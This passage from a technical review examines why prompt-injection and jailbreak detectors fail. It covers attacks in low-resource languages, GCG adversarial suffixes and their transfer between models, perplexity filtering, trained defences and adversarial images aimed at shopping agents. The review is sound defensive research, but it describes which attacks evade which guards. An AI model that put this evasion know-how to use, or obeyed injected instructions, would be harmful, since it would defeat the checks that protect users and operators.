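Some invented numbers show how these gaps combine. Suppose a detector has a recall of 95% in English and 40% in another language, L. The model obeys injected text 90% of the time in English but only 50% of the time in L, which it understands less well. If the detector's misses are independent of whether the model obeys, the chance that an attack passes and works is

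$$(1 - 0.95) \times 0.90 = 4.5\% \text{ in English}, \qquad (1 - 0.40) \times 0.50 = 30\% \text{ in L.}$$

An attack in L is almost seven times as likely to succeed, even though the model is worse at L.

An average over the traffic hides this. If 98% of messages are in English and 2% in L, the average recall is 93.9%, which looks fine. But attackers don't have to choose languages in the same proportions as customers, and one who always writes in L succeeds 30% of the time. The figure that matters for security is the highest success rate in any language:

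$$\max_{\ell}\,(1 - R_\ell)\,O_\ell,$$

where $R_\ell$ is the detector's recall in language $\ell$ and $O_\ell$ is how often the model obeys injected text in it. Raising English recall from 95% to 99% would lift the average to 97.8% without making the attacker's best option any worse. To bring L down to the English figure of 4.5%, the operator would have to raise recall in L to 91%.

The result also depends on the model. If the operator switches to a model that follows injected instructions in L as often as in English, the success rate in L rises to 54% with no change to the detector. If the model followed only 5% of injected instructions in L, the rate would be 3%, and attacks in English would succeed more often. The most dangerous languages are therefore probably those with enough text for a large model to learn them but few labelled attacks for training a detector.

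The independence assumption may make L look worse than it is. A clumsy translation is harder for the detector to recognise and also harder for the model to follow, so the attacks that get past the detector may be the least likely to work.

Some operators can avoid the problem by accepting only languages they have tested. A shop that serves customers in two languages could send messages in any other language to a person. An email assistant can't do this so easily, because its users may get legitimate mail in any language.

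### Translated jailbreaks since 2023

The best-known results on attacks in other languages are from 2023 and concern low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models. *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) summarizes them. Deng and colleagues compiled 314 harmful prompts in several languages and found that an early version of GPT-3.5 gave harmful answers to 83.5% of the Kiswahili ones. Yong and colleagues found that translation into low-resource languages worked about as well as far more elaborate jailbreaks. In widely used languages other than English, models refused about as often as they did in English.

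Plain translation is now much less effective. In May 2026, Marx and Dunaiski reported testing seven commercial models with prompts from the same collection in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek-V3 gave harmful answers to more than 10% of the prompts in any language, and its highest rate was 17.4%. Every model had its lowest rate in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant. The comparison with 2023 is loose because the models differ and only 47 prompts passed the translation quality check.

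Conversations that spread the harmful request over several turns were much more successful. The paper's results section gives an average harmful-response rate of 59.8% with machine translation and 75.8% when native speakers held the conversation. Its conclusion gives 59.5% and 77.1%, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

These averages are poor evidence of a language gap because they include English, which had the highest success rate of the five languages in the automated tests, at 72.7%. That comparison somewhat favours English, since the conversations came from jailbreaks that had already succeeded in English. Without English, the unweighted averages for the other four languages are about 57% with machine translation and 68% with native speakers. The attacks seem to succeed mostly because of the conversation and much less because of the language.

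Marx and Dunaiski attribute the improvement with native speakers to better translation. Some of their data supports this, since the models gave more irrelevant or garbled answers in isiXhosa and isiZulu, which had the worst machine translations. But human testers also raised the rate by 15 points in English, which needed no translation, compared with 12 to 13 points in isiXhosa and isiZulu. The gain might be explained entirely by the native speakers' ability to adapt to the model's replies, which the automated script couldn't do.

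The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not apply to current models. The study also tested the models directly through their developers' interfaces, with no separate detector to measure.

### Translating first

The simplest remedy is to translate every input into English and run an English detector on the result. The operator then needs only one detector and one set of training data. A 2025 study by Bell and colleagues, cited by Alanova and colleagues, found that translating text before classifying it detected toxic text better than classifying the original, especially in low-resource languages.

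*Sentra-Guard* (2025) describes a detector of this kind and claims that it caught over 96% of attacks for every combination of language and model, but the same passage gives only "exceeding 94%" for Arabic and Hindi. The developers also report 99.98% accuracy on one test set. These near-perfect results come from the developers' own tests and are weak evidence of how well the detector would work against an attacker who targets it.

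A translation of an attack fails if it no longer contains the attack. *HaloGuard 1.0* used language models to translate hundreds of thousands of training prompts and recorded what went wrong. The models typically refused 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in a given language. An English keyword check missed one refusal in Swahili, which entered the data labelled as harmless. In Yoruba, one provider's model often got stuck repeating itself. Other translations could soften a harmful request or shorten it to a summary.

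In a live system, any of these errors would give the English detector harmless text instead of the attack. An operator can treat a refusal or a repetitive loop as a warning, but a softened translation looks normal. Checking the translation with another model doesn't reliably solve this. In a small Amharic trial, the checking model rejected 29 of 30 translations that other checks, including a manual review, had found accurate. The team then switched the check off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba, where translation errors are especially likely.

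Translation also adds a step for every input, whatever the input's length. If the translator is a language model, it may follow an injected instruction instead of translating it.

### Comparing meanings across languages

A detector can skip translation if it uses a multilingual embedding model, which turns sentences in many languages into vectors and places similar meanings close together. Alanova and colleagues built a codebook of 13,811 English attack prompts and stored a vector $c$ for each. For a new input $x$ with vector $f(x)$, the detector computes

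$$s(x) = \max_{c}\, f(x)^{\top} c,$$

the similarity to the closest stored attack, and flags the input if $s(x)$ reaches a threshold. The method needs no training and no attacks in the other languages. The table gives its recall at a false-positive rate of about 1%, with the best overall embedding model.

| Test set | English | Russian, Chinese and Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| safe-guard-prompt-injection | 91.9% | 78.5–87.7% |
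| prompt-injection-safety | 25.6% | 20.1–22.8% |
| JailbreakBench | 23.0% | 14.0–21.0% |
| Aegis 2.0 (mixed harmful content) | 3.3% | 4.5–6.4% |

The type of attack affected recall far more than the language did. Translation lowered recall by 4 to 13 points on the first set, while English recall differed by almost 89 points between the first and last sets. On the last set, recall was lowest in English. The codebook transfers fairly well to other languages, but it only detects attacks that resemble those already in it. Even on the second set, which comes from the same collection as the codebook, it missed three quarters of the English attacks.

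Each language also needs its own threshold. On the second set, a false-positive rate of just over 1% required a threshold of 0.79 in English but about 0.74 in Arabic, because translated prompts are less similar to the English codebook whether they are harmful or not. An operator who uses one of these thresholds for both languages will either miss more attacks in Arabic at 0.79 or block more harmless English prompts at 0.74.

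Alanova and colleagues report that their filter cut successful jailbreaks on the second set by 96.2%. They describe using a single threshold of 0.66 for all languages. At the higher threshold of 0.725, the filter flagged 28% of the harmless English prompts in this set, so the 96.2% reduction probably came with a false-positive rate far above 1%. The reduction on Aegis 2.0 was 18.6%.

Jiang and colleagues train the vectors instead of using them unchanged, so that jailbreaks with the same intent are close together across languages and far from harmless prompts. The detector's F1 was 98.5%, and it averaged 97.1% on languages absent from its training. The training data has only 1,239 jailbreaks across 11 languages, and the team produced it by translating English prompts, so the high scores may not carry over to attacks that people write directly in other languages.

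### Thirteen languages for a hundred

Developers can also train a detector in several languages and rely on the training to carry over to related ones. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) set out to cover 100 languages this way. They translated a set of harmful prompts into all 100 and used the average vector for each language to group the languages into eight clusters. They then trained the detector on one or two well-resourced languages from each cluster, 13 in total.

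The larger version of CREST had an average F1 of 86.3 in English and between 82.6 and 86.3 in 11 low-resource languages that weren't in its training data. Icelandic had the lowest score, although it uses the Latin alphabet. Bansal and Mishra suggest that its complex word forms make the model split words into many small fragments.

Training directly in the low-resource language added little. In Sindhi, a model trained on Sindhi scored 85.6 and one trained on Hindi 86.1. In Assamese, the corresponding scores were 84.7 and 83.9. Distance between languages mattered more. On languages of the Indian cluster, a model trained on Chinese scored 82.7, one trained on Hindi 86.3, and one trained on both 87.6.

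CREST also did well on messages that switch between languages. On a public test set of these prompts, the smaller CREST scored 93.2 and the larger 92.5. The best competitor, a version of PolyGuard with 2.5 billion parameters, scored 90.6, while Llama Guard 3 scored 76.9 and DuoGuard 53.1. A guard can therefore do well in each language separately and still have trouble with sentences that combine them, though PolyGuard's score shows that this isn't inevitable.

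The main weakness is that the training data and most of the tests used machine translations. A detector trained on translated text may do well on other translations and badly on what native speakers write. On Cultural Kaleidoscope, a collection of naturally occurring material, the larger CREST scored only 56.8, below the smaller version (69.4) and DuoGuard (76.6). The larger CREST did better on IndicSafe, another collection with local safety labels, scoring 81.8. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge the limitation. They also report only F1, so an operator can't tell how many harmless messages CREST would flag in Georgian or Hausa.

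### Harmless examples in every language

Adding translated attacks to the training data while leaving the harmless examples in English can teach a classifier to treat a non-Latin script as evidence of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that this happened in an early version, when nearly all the non-English training text was harmful. That version classified the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as unsafe with near certainty.

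To fix this, the team paired prompts as Corll did for Mirror. They translated each harmful prompt, along with a harmless one on the same topic, into 46 languages besides English. For example, a request for help with fraud might be paired with one from someone writing a fraud-prevention course.

Too many harmless translations cause the opposite error, making the guard miss harmful prompts. When the team added languages without limits, harmless translations grew to 65.6% of the data, and the guard caught less on English benchmarks. The released version caps how many examples each language can contribute on each topic.

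The report gives a ratio of about one harmful to one harmless example per language, but its own breakdown shows that only 25% to 36% of the examples in each non-English group are harmful. The team also evaluated the final model primarily on English. The smaller version's average F1 of 90.9 shows that adding 46 languages didn't ruin the English results, but it doesn't measure how well the guard works in Tamil or Somali.

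### Evidence on prompt injection

Most of the evidence in this section concerns harmful requests, not prompt injection. A request for help with a crime is still about a crime after translation, so a detector can look for that subject. An injection may have no suspicious subject in any language, so these results may not apply to it.

Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026) provide the most direct comparison in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*. In September 2026 they ran fifteen guards on the same 4,417 injections in English and Russian. Ten guards caught more in Russian and five caught more in English. The table shows six of the fifteen.

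| Guard | Injections caught in English | Injections caught in Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 0.6 billion parameters | 73% | 89.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety | 83% | 93.0% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason, 8 billion parameters | 90% | 90.9% |
| SingGuard-2B | 76% | 74.2% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 71% | 60.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66% | 52.9% |

Most of these guards are weakest against attacks in English. An operator who assumed that guards always work best in English would therefore look for the weakness in the wrong languages.

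The test set contains only attacks, so a guard could score higher in Russian simply because it flags Russian text more readily, as the early HaloGuard did with Chinese. A separate test by Oblakov and colleagues makes this less likely, because the fifteen guards had false-positive rates between about 1% and 9% on ordinary Russian requests. But that test covered harmful topics, so a guard could still flag harmless Russian text that resembles an injection.

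The authors have a stake in the results because they work for HiveTraceLab, which develops one of the guards. That guard caught 99.9% of the Russian injections, but at least 27.1% of the injection set overlaps with the guard's training data. The authors disclose this overlap, which doesn't affect the results for other companies' guards.

A guard can do better in Russian than in English on harmful requests but worse in Russian on injections. On a public collection of harmful requests, Llama Guard 3 caught 62.3% in English and 69.6% in Russian, but on injections it was about 11 points weaker in Russian. WildGuard, another guard, caught 90.9% of the harmful requests in English and 73.6% in Russian, which would make it a poor choice for a Russian service however well it scores in English.

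Some false alarms come from how people type. Russian speakers who forget to switch their keyboard layout produce strings of Latin letters and punctuation. HiveTraceGuard-Pro flagged 1.6% of harmless Russian requests in ordinary spelling and 26.2% of those typed in the wrong layout.

Attacks on real websites often mix languages in a simpler way. In 24.4% of the page pairs in *BrowseSafe++*, the injection and the page have no language in common, usually because the injection is in English and the page is in another language. These injections can still work. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) placed English injections in documents in 20 other languages and reports injection rates of 66% to 99.5% for its stronger attack on six recent models with no defence.

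An attacker may therefore have little need to translate an injection, which would help explain why so many are in English. But *BrowseSafe++* found candidate pages with an existing classifier and a list of regular expressions. If those tools are weaker in other languages, they would have missed many non-English attacks, so the collection can't show that such attacks are rare.

Few developers have built detectors specifically for injections in several languages. *MIPIAD* (2026) describes one for instructions hidden in documents, emails, tables, web pages and code, with more than 1.43 million English and Bangla templates. Its developers designed it to extend to other languages but have validated it only on those two.

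## Text perturbations fitted to one model

An attacker finds an adversarial perturbation by optimising against a model, keeping whatever changes have the desired effect on the output. The result doesn't have to be readable, unlike a translated attack, which a person who knows the language can still read. In text, researchers have mostly studied the adversarial suffix, a short string added to the end of a prompt. The best-known method for finding one is GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023.

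### What the attacker optimises

A language model writes its reply one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose it would normally refuse a request $x$. The attacker chooses a target answer $y$, usually just the opening words of a compliant reply, and looks for a suffix $s$ that makes $y$ more likely:

$$\min_{s} L(s), \qquad L(s) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x \oplus s) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x \oplus s,\ y_{<i}).$$

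Here $\oplus$ joins two strings, $y_1, \dots, y_n$ are the target's tokens, $y_{<i}$ are the tokens before the $i$-th, and $p_\theta$ is the probability under the model with parameters $\theta$. Because of the minus sign, the loss is smaller when the target is more likely. If a three-token target has probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.0004 and the loss is 7.8. If a suffix raises only the first probability, to 0.6, the product rises to 0.24 and the loss falls to 1.4.

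Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, treat this as the common objective of attacks with quite different search methods. The objective also applies to prompt injection with little change, except that the prompt contains the user's instruction and the data with the injected request, and $y$ is a response to the injected request. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, adapted GCG in this way to test a defence.

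A small loss does not guarantee a successful attack, because a model can begin by agreeing and then write nothing useful. AutoDAN, one of the methods that Du and colleagues tested, stops as soon as the reply contains no refusal. On two of the three models they had trained to resist suffixes, every reply that met this criterion was harmless, and on the third 96% were. Scoring a test by searching replies for refusals can overstate the attack success rate for the same reason.

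### Strings that share no words

The objective doesn't take meaning into account. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, so there are more than $(10^5)^{20} = 10^{100}$ possible suffixes of 20 tokens. A pattern list can cover a large number of strings if they are variants of a known phrase, but successful suffixes need not have a phrase in common.

The suffixes also differ from one run to the next. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful questions, changing only the random seed. Each question yielded 100 distinct suffixes, so a blocklist containing the first 99 would not have matched the last one.

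A jailbreak suffix leaves the harmful request before it in plain text, so a guard that looks for harmful subject matter can still flag it. Du and colleagues ran five attacks on three open models and measured an average success rate of 53% with no defence. When either WildGuard or GuardReasoner checked the prompt first, the rate was at most 4% for every attack and model. With Llama Guard, it averaged 26%. The guards probably did better because the attackers had fitted their suffixes only to the chat models.

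An injected request may have no harmful subject for a guard to detect. In Chen and colleagues' example, it is a question about dinosaurs.

### Measuring how unlikely a text is

Perplexity filtering relies on the random appearance of many suffixes. The filter passes the text through a language model $q$, which may be different from the protected model, and measures how well $q$ predicts each token:

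$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log q(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right).$$

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Suppose the four tokens of an ordinary phrase have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.25. Their product is 0.0025, so the perplexity is $400^{1/4} \approx 4.5$. A string of four tokens, each with a probability of 0.0001, has a perplexity of 10,000. A filter with a threshold between these values would pass the phrase and flag the string.

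Averaging perplexity over a long message weakens the signal from a short suffix. If 400 tokens of normal prose have a perplexity of 20 and a 20-token suffix has a perplexity of 10,000, the whole message has a perplexity of about 27. Scoring short windows separately makes the suffix visible again but adds false alarms on long documents, as it does for Prompt Guard 2.

The filter can't distinguish an attack from harmless text that $q$ predicts badly. A model trained on little Yoruba will give ordinary Yoruba sentences low probabilities, and therefore high scores. Source code with unusual variable names, log files and lists of part numbers can also score high. A better scoring model would help with Yoruba, but not with a randomly generated password or access key, which is unpredictable by design. An agent's tool outputs often contain such strings. Raising the threshold enough to let these strings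 pass also lets some attack suffixes through.

The results from Du and colleagues show that the effect of a perplexity filter depends heavily on the attack. Each cell gives the attack success rate without a defence and then with the filter.

| Attack | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B | Vicuna 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 28% → 4% | 7% → 3% | 71% → 9% |
| Transfer, a variant designed to work on other models | 89% → 83% | 38% → 31% | 81% → 1% |
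| AutoDAN | 61% → 61% | 29% → 29% | 49% → 49% |
| JSAA | 94% → 94% | 85% → 85% | 77% → 77% |

The filter stopped most of GCG's successful attacks on two of the models, but none of AutoDAN's or JSAA's. AutoDAN produces readable prompts, which give the filter little to detect. JSAA's prompts may pass because they contain enough ordinary prose to lower the average. The comparison also covers delay and memory but not false alarms, so the 4% for GCG on Qwen doesn't show how many harmless messages the filter would block.

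An attacker can require a suffix to be fluent as well as effective, and a fluent suffix has low perplexity by definition. This requirement rules out most of the strings that would otherwise work. The AdvPrompter method normally generates readable suffixes, but Chen and colleagues relaxed that requirement to get stronger injections. Readable text also contains patterns that a trained classifier can recognise. A perplexity filter can therefore still make attacks harder, but the evidence in the table suggests that it mainly stops the 2023 attack.

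GCG is still a standard test. All the studies discussed in this section used it, although newer methods did better on most of the models in the table. It is slow (Chen and colleagues report over 30 minutes per sample), and it needs the model's internal gradients, which companies don't provide for closed models. An attacker can instead fit a suffix to an open model and send it to a closed one. Du and colleagues tried this, using the variant designed for transfer to fit suffixes to three undefended open models. The success rate was between 1% and 22% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 Mini. All three closed models are now old, so these rates shouldn't be used as estimates for current ones. The adaptive searches that beat recent detectors used readable text.

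### How specific is "model-specific"?

Transfer is a matter of degree. Let $A_{m \to m'}$ be the attack success rate on model $m'$ of suffixes fitted to model $m$. One simple measure is the ratio

$$T = \frac{A_{m \to m'}}{A_{m \to m}}.$$

If $T$ is near 0, the suffixes work far less often on $m'$ than on $m$. If it is near 1, they work about as well on both. In tests by Du and colleagues, suffixes fitted to Vicuna succeeded 81% of the time on Vicuna, 10% on Llama 2 and 48% on Yi 1.5. $T$ is therefore about 0.12 for Llama 2 and 0.59 for Yi 1.5, so the suffixes are quite specific to Vicuna when compared with Llama 2, but much less so when compared with Yi 1.5.

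Suffixes fitted to Llama 3 succeeded more often on Yi (47%) than on Llama 3 itself (38%). Yi may answer many of the prompts without any suffix. A fair test of transfer should count only prompts that the target model refuses without a suffix, as Ball and colleagues did when they mapped transfer between models.

Their study also measured transfer between prompts, meaning whether a suffix fitted to one question also works when appended to another. For each of four small open models, they tried 10,000 suffixes on the 99 questions each suffix wasn't fitted to, a total of 990,000 combinations per model. Success depended on the model, the prompt and the suffix. Suffixes often worked on Qwen 2.5 but rarely on Llama 3.2. Some questions were vulnerable to many suffixes, and some suffixes worked on many questions. A few suffixes failed on the question they were made for but succeeded on others.

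To find out why, Ball and colleagues looked at the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Earlier work had found a refusal direction in these activations. Researchers compute it as the average activation for harmful prompts minus the average for harmless ones:

$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}.$$

Adding $v$ to a model's activations makes it refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it makes the model refuse less. The effect of a suffix along this direction, which the paper calls the suffix push, is

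$$\Delta = \langle a(x), v \rangle - \langle a(x \oplus s), v \rangle,$$

where $a(\cdot)$ is the activation for a text and the angle brackets denote the dot product. A large $\Delta$ means that the suffix moved the prompt a long way from refusal. One standard deviation more push multiplied the odds of success by between about 4 and 35, depending on the model. How closely two questions resembled each other in meaning explained less than 5% of the variation. A tester therefore can't assume that a suffix fitted to a question about fraud will be dangerous mainly for other questions about fraud.

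Suffixes fitted to Llama 3.2, the harder model to jailbreak, worked better on Qwen than suffixes fitted to Qwen did on Llama. So few of the Qwen suffixes succeeded on Llama that the statistical analysis found no significant predictors in that direction. Because the transfer rate depends on which model the attacker started with, saying only that the suffixes transfer between Llama and Qwen would be misleading.

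Transfer rates between prompts vary just as widely. In one part of the study, 552 of 40,000 combinations of suffix and prompt (1.4%) worked on Llama 3.2. In *AnchorRep*, Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026) measured a rate of 51.3% on Mistral 7B for suffixes reused on unrelated prompts. The two experiments differ in more than the model, but the second rate is nearly forty times the first, so it is hard to call GCG suffixes in general either specific to one prompt or universal.

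### Training a model so that suffixes stop transferring

In AnchorRep, a defence from September 2026, Wertheizer and colleagues add a small set of trainable weights to a model and train them to push its internal representations of harmful prompts away from those of a second, frozen model. Other parts of the training objective keep the defended model's responses to harmless prompts close to what they were before training. The method uses 30 harmful prompts and no attack strings.

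On Mistral 7B, the success rate of reused suffixes fell from 51.3% to 1.8%. The team also collected 2,000 attacks fitted to 20 models and sent them to five defended models. At most 1.1% succeeded on any of them, compared with 36% on Mistral without the defence. Refusal rates on a benchmark of harmless but sensitive-sounding prompts rose or fell by at most 7.7 percentage points.

Defended models sometimes produced fluent replies with no usable content, such as descriptions of invented devices. The researchers checked every apparent jailbreak of a defended model by hand and didn't count these replies. This rule is sensible, but the drop in successful jailbreaks is only as large as it appears if they checked the undefended models' replies the same way.

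The explanation for why the method works is less well supported than its results. Wertheizer and colleagues argue that suffixes transfer because models share an internal geometry. Within families of related models, they found a rank correlation of 0.91 between how similar two models' representations were and how well suffixes transferred between them. Across families the correlation was −0.34, so suffixes tended to transfer somewhat less between models with more similar representations. The defence may work for a different reason, perhaps because it changes how the model processes harmful prompts.

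Attackers can also fit new attacks to the defended model. GCG suffixes made this way succeeded at most 2% of the time, but other attacks did better. TAP, which rewords the request, succeeded 42% of the time on the defended Llama 3, compared with 50% on the original. An attack that directly alters the model's input vectors succeeded between 40% and 88% of the time on the two largest models, but attackers who can only send text can't use it.

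TrapSuffix, a defence that Du and colleagues published in February 2026, fine-tunes the model to draw the attacker's search towards certain rare tokens, which either lead to harmless replies or mark the suffix as suspicious. The researchers took suffixes fitted to three base models and tried them on the fine-tuned versions, where the success rate fell to zero for all three.

The fine-tuned versions in this experiment were trained specifically as a defence, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning in general protects a model against suffixes made for its public base version. A company that fine-tunes an open model on its own customer conversations has no reason to expect the same protection. The harmful questions for training and testing also came from the same collection of 100, which may have made the defence look stronger than it is.

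The paper counts an attack as successful only if it works and contains too few of the rare tokens for the defenders to trace it. Across five attacks and three models, 124 of about 1,500 attempts (roughly 8%) produced a jailbreak. Tracing removed 109 of these from the count, leaving about 1% of attempts. (The abstract gives "below 0.01%", apparently because someone read a rate of 0.01 as a percentage.) For an operator who wants to prevent harmful replies, 8% is the relevant figure unless the system checks for the tokens before it answers.

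Such a check would also raise false alarms. Du and colleagues suggest setting the tracing threshold at the 80th percentile of scores for ordinary text, which would allow up to 20% of harmless prompts to exceed it.

They also tested attackers who knew the rare tokens and searched for longer. None of the 25 attempts at each setting succeeded. But these tests used GCG on Qwen, and GCG had succeeded on only 16% of a 25-prompt sample with no defence, while JSAA had succeeded on 94% of the full set. The tests therefore don't establish whether an adaptive version of JSAA would also fail.

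### Testing with somebody else's suffixes

Whether a benchmark that includes adversarial suffixes tests against attackers who optimise depends on where the suffixes came from. In October 2026, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark for agents that work through a computer's command line. It has 40 tasks, such as fixing bugs and configuring software, and 56 injection attacks hidden in files, terminal output and other material the agent reads. Across 19 models, an average of 19.6% of attacks succeeded, as judged by a language model.

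INFUSE can append GCG suffixes to its attacks. All of these suffixes come from runs on Llama 3 8B, which isn't among the 19 models tested. The 19 include two later Llama models, on which the suffixes might work better than on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the notation above, tests with these suffixes measure $A_{m \to m'}$ with Llama 3 8B as $m$. An attacker who can optimise against the deployed model achieves $A_{m' \to m'}$, which may be much higher.

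A low success rate in such a test could mean that the model resists suffixes in general or that these particular suffixes don't suit it, and the test doesn't distinguish between the two. The paper doesn't give a separate success rate for attacks with a suffix, so its overall averages aren't evidence about optimised text. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that, apart from GCG on open models, they didn't study attackers who adapt to the model under test.

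Even the software around the model can change the result. Nguyen and colleagues took attacks that had succeeded in their own agent program and replayed them in two commercial coding tools, with the same model and task. Only 102 of 456 (22.4%) still worked. Some of that decline may not be due to the tools, because attacks chosen for having succeeded once will usually succeed less often when repeated. Rerunning them in the original program would have shown how much of the decline this explains.

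The safety guards in INFUSE had limited effect, even though the attacks weren't fitted to them. On a subset of tasks chosen because agents were vulnerable to attack on them, attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time without a defence and about 44% of the time with either Llama Guard or Qwen's guard.

SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers to the user's instruction over answers to an injected one. Chen and colleagues tested it against attackers with full access to the defended model, a harder test than most because, as they note, real attackers usually don't have that access. Handwritten injections never succeeded. Success rates for optimised injections were mostly below 10%, and the strongest attack on Llama 3 8B succeeded 8% of the time. An earlier defence, StruQ, had failed against optimised injections more than half the time.

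This is better evidence than a transfer test, but it still covers only the attacks the researchers ran. Chen and colleagues later built Meta SecAlign with an improved version of the method. In INFUSE, attacks on the 70-billion-parameter version succeeded 7.8% of the time, compared with 29.6% for the model it was based on. But on different tasks, the adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues defeated Meta SecAlign almost every time.

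The value of a transfer test depends on whether attackers can obtain the target model. An operator who runs an unmodified open model has to assume that attackers can fit a suffix to that exact model. For a closed model, transferred suffixes are a more realistic test, provided they come from several source models, because transfer rates differ so much between pairs of source and target models.

### The detector is also a model

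Attackers can also fit text to the detector. An attacker with a copy of a trained classifier can search for changes that lower its score, just as GCG searches for changes that raise the probability of an answer. The scoring model in a perplexity filter can be attacked the same way. The text still has to work on the protected model, and fitting it to both models makes the attacker's search harder. WildGuard's success against suffixes fitted only to the chat model doesn't show how much harder.

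An operator who uses a public detector can train a private version of it, so that an attacker has to fit perturbations to the public version and rely on them transferring to the private one. The protection this gives depends on how well they transfer. TrapSuffix can't establish how well perturbations transfer between detectors, because the versions that resisted transfer in that paper were chat models trained to resist it.

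## Images, audio and other inputs a text detector does not read

Many models now accept images and audio as well as text, so an attacker can put the payload in a picture or a recording, which a text-only detector never receives.

### A shopping agent and two product photos

Suppose a user asks a web agent to buy a kettle. The agent runs on a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and writes text. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how these agents usually work. The software takes a screenshot of the shop's page and lists the elements the agent could click, each with a label. The model receives the screenshot, the list and the user's request, and replies with a short explanation and a command such as "click 21". The software discards the explanation, clicks element 21, then takes a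 new screenshot and repeats the process.

A dishonest seller can't change the shop's code but can upload a product photo. The photo might contain printed instructions for shopping agents to choose the seller's kettle. Or it might show only the kettle, with pixel values that the seller has altered slightly by optimising against a model until the agent clicks on it. A person could read the printed instructions but would probably notice nothing odd about the altered pixels.

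Optical character recognition (OCR) software can extract the words from the readable photo and pass them to a text detector, which then checks them as it would check an email. This does not work for the wordless photo, which has no text to extract.

Studies of these attacks differ in how much of the page the attacker controls. Han et al. and *MIRAGE* (2026) limit the attacker to one region, such as a product picture. *WebInject* (2025) has the attacker spread an imperceptible change over the whole page, which normally only the site's owner could do.

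### How much room pixels offer

A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,000 gives an attacker

$$20 \times \log_2 128{,}000 \approx 339 \text{ bits}$$

of choice, where one bit is a choice between two options. A colour image of 336 by 336 pixels consists of $336 \times 336 \times 3 = 338{,}688$ values, each between 0 and 255. If the attacker may move each value up to 8 steps either way, it has 17 possible settings, and the image offers

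$$338{,}688 \times \log_2 17 \approx 1.4 \text{ million bits.}$$

The true figure is slightly lower, because a value close to 0 or 255 can't go both up and down by the full amount. Even a thumbnail of 100 by 100 pixels gives an attacker about 123,000 bits, more than 360 times as many as the suffix.

These numbers measure how many inputs an attacker can choose from, not how often attacks succeed. Nearly all possible images would have no useful effect on the model, and 339 bits are enough for many text attacks. The extra choice may even hinder an attacker who wants one image to work on many models.

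### One image against many models

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, July 2024) reports a search across more than 40 open models for universal jailbreak images, which make a model answer many different harmful requests. Each image jailbroke the model it was fitted to but had little or no effect on others, even those with the same image encoder or language model. Images fitted to eight models at once worked on all eight but on no other models.

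Attack images fitted to one model partly worked on near-identical models. A language model scored how harmful and useful the answers were, and one image reached about 87.5% on the model it was fitted to. On three models that started from the same weights but were trained on additional data, the image raised the score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. Training for three passes through the same data instead of one also weakened the effect, with scores of about 40% under attack and about 30% without it.

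Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly left open the possibility that transferable images exist, and they offered two possible explanations for why they didn't find any. One involves the connector, a small network that converts the image encoder's output into vectors the language model can process. Images did not transfer between two models that differed only in whether the connector had first been trained separately, which suggests that the connector strongly affects transfer. The other explanation is that there are so many possible images that an optimiser can find one that works on eight models at once but not on a ninth.

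Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, developed the first explanation with a simple model. Take a network that turns an input $x$ into an internal representation $\phi(x)$ of $H$ numbers and outputs $w \cdot \phi(x)$. A second network computes exactly the same function, but its representation is rotated by a matrix $Q$, and its weights are rotated to match. Any change to $x$ affects both outputs equally. A change $\delta$ to the representation itself shifts the first output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. If $Q$ is a random rotation and $\delta$ is the most damaging change of its size for the first network, the average size of the effect on the second, as a share of the effect on the first, is roughly

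$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}},$$

or about 1.2% when $H$ is 4,096. In this picture, text is input that all language models share. An image acts more like a direct change to the representation, because each model's connector translates it differently.

The experimental results are broadly consistent with this. Text suffixes fitted to pairs of vision-language models also worked on some of the 14 others, with success rates from 0 to 100%. But Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and they tested only models with a separate connector. They also cite research suggesting that larger models develop increasingly similar representations, which would make images transfer more easily.

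Universal jailbreak images have improved since 2024. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) report that a single image raised the average rate of harmful answers from 20% to 32% on three small or older commercial models, and by 23 to 46 percentage points on open models it wasn't fitted to. The 2024 study is therefore weak evidence that a closed model is safe from images fitted to an open one.

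### Clicks and voice commands

Readable attacks on web agents don't need optimisation to work. In *AdInject* (2025), agents based on models such as GPT-4o clicked on malicious adverts at rates that often exceeded 60%.

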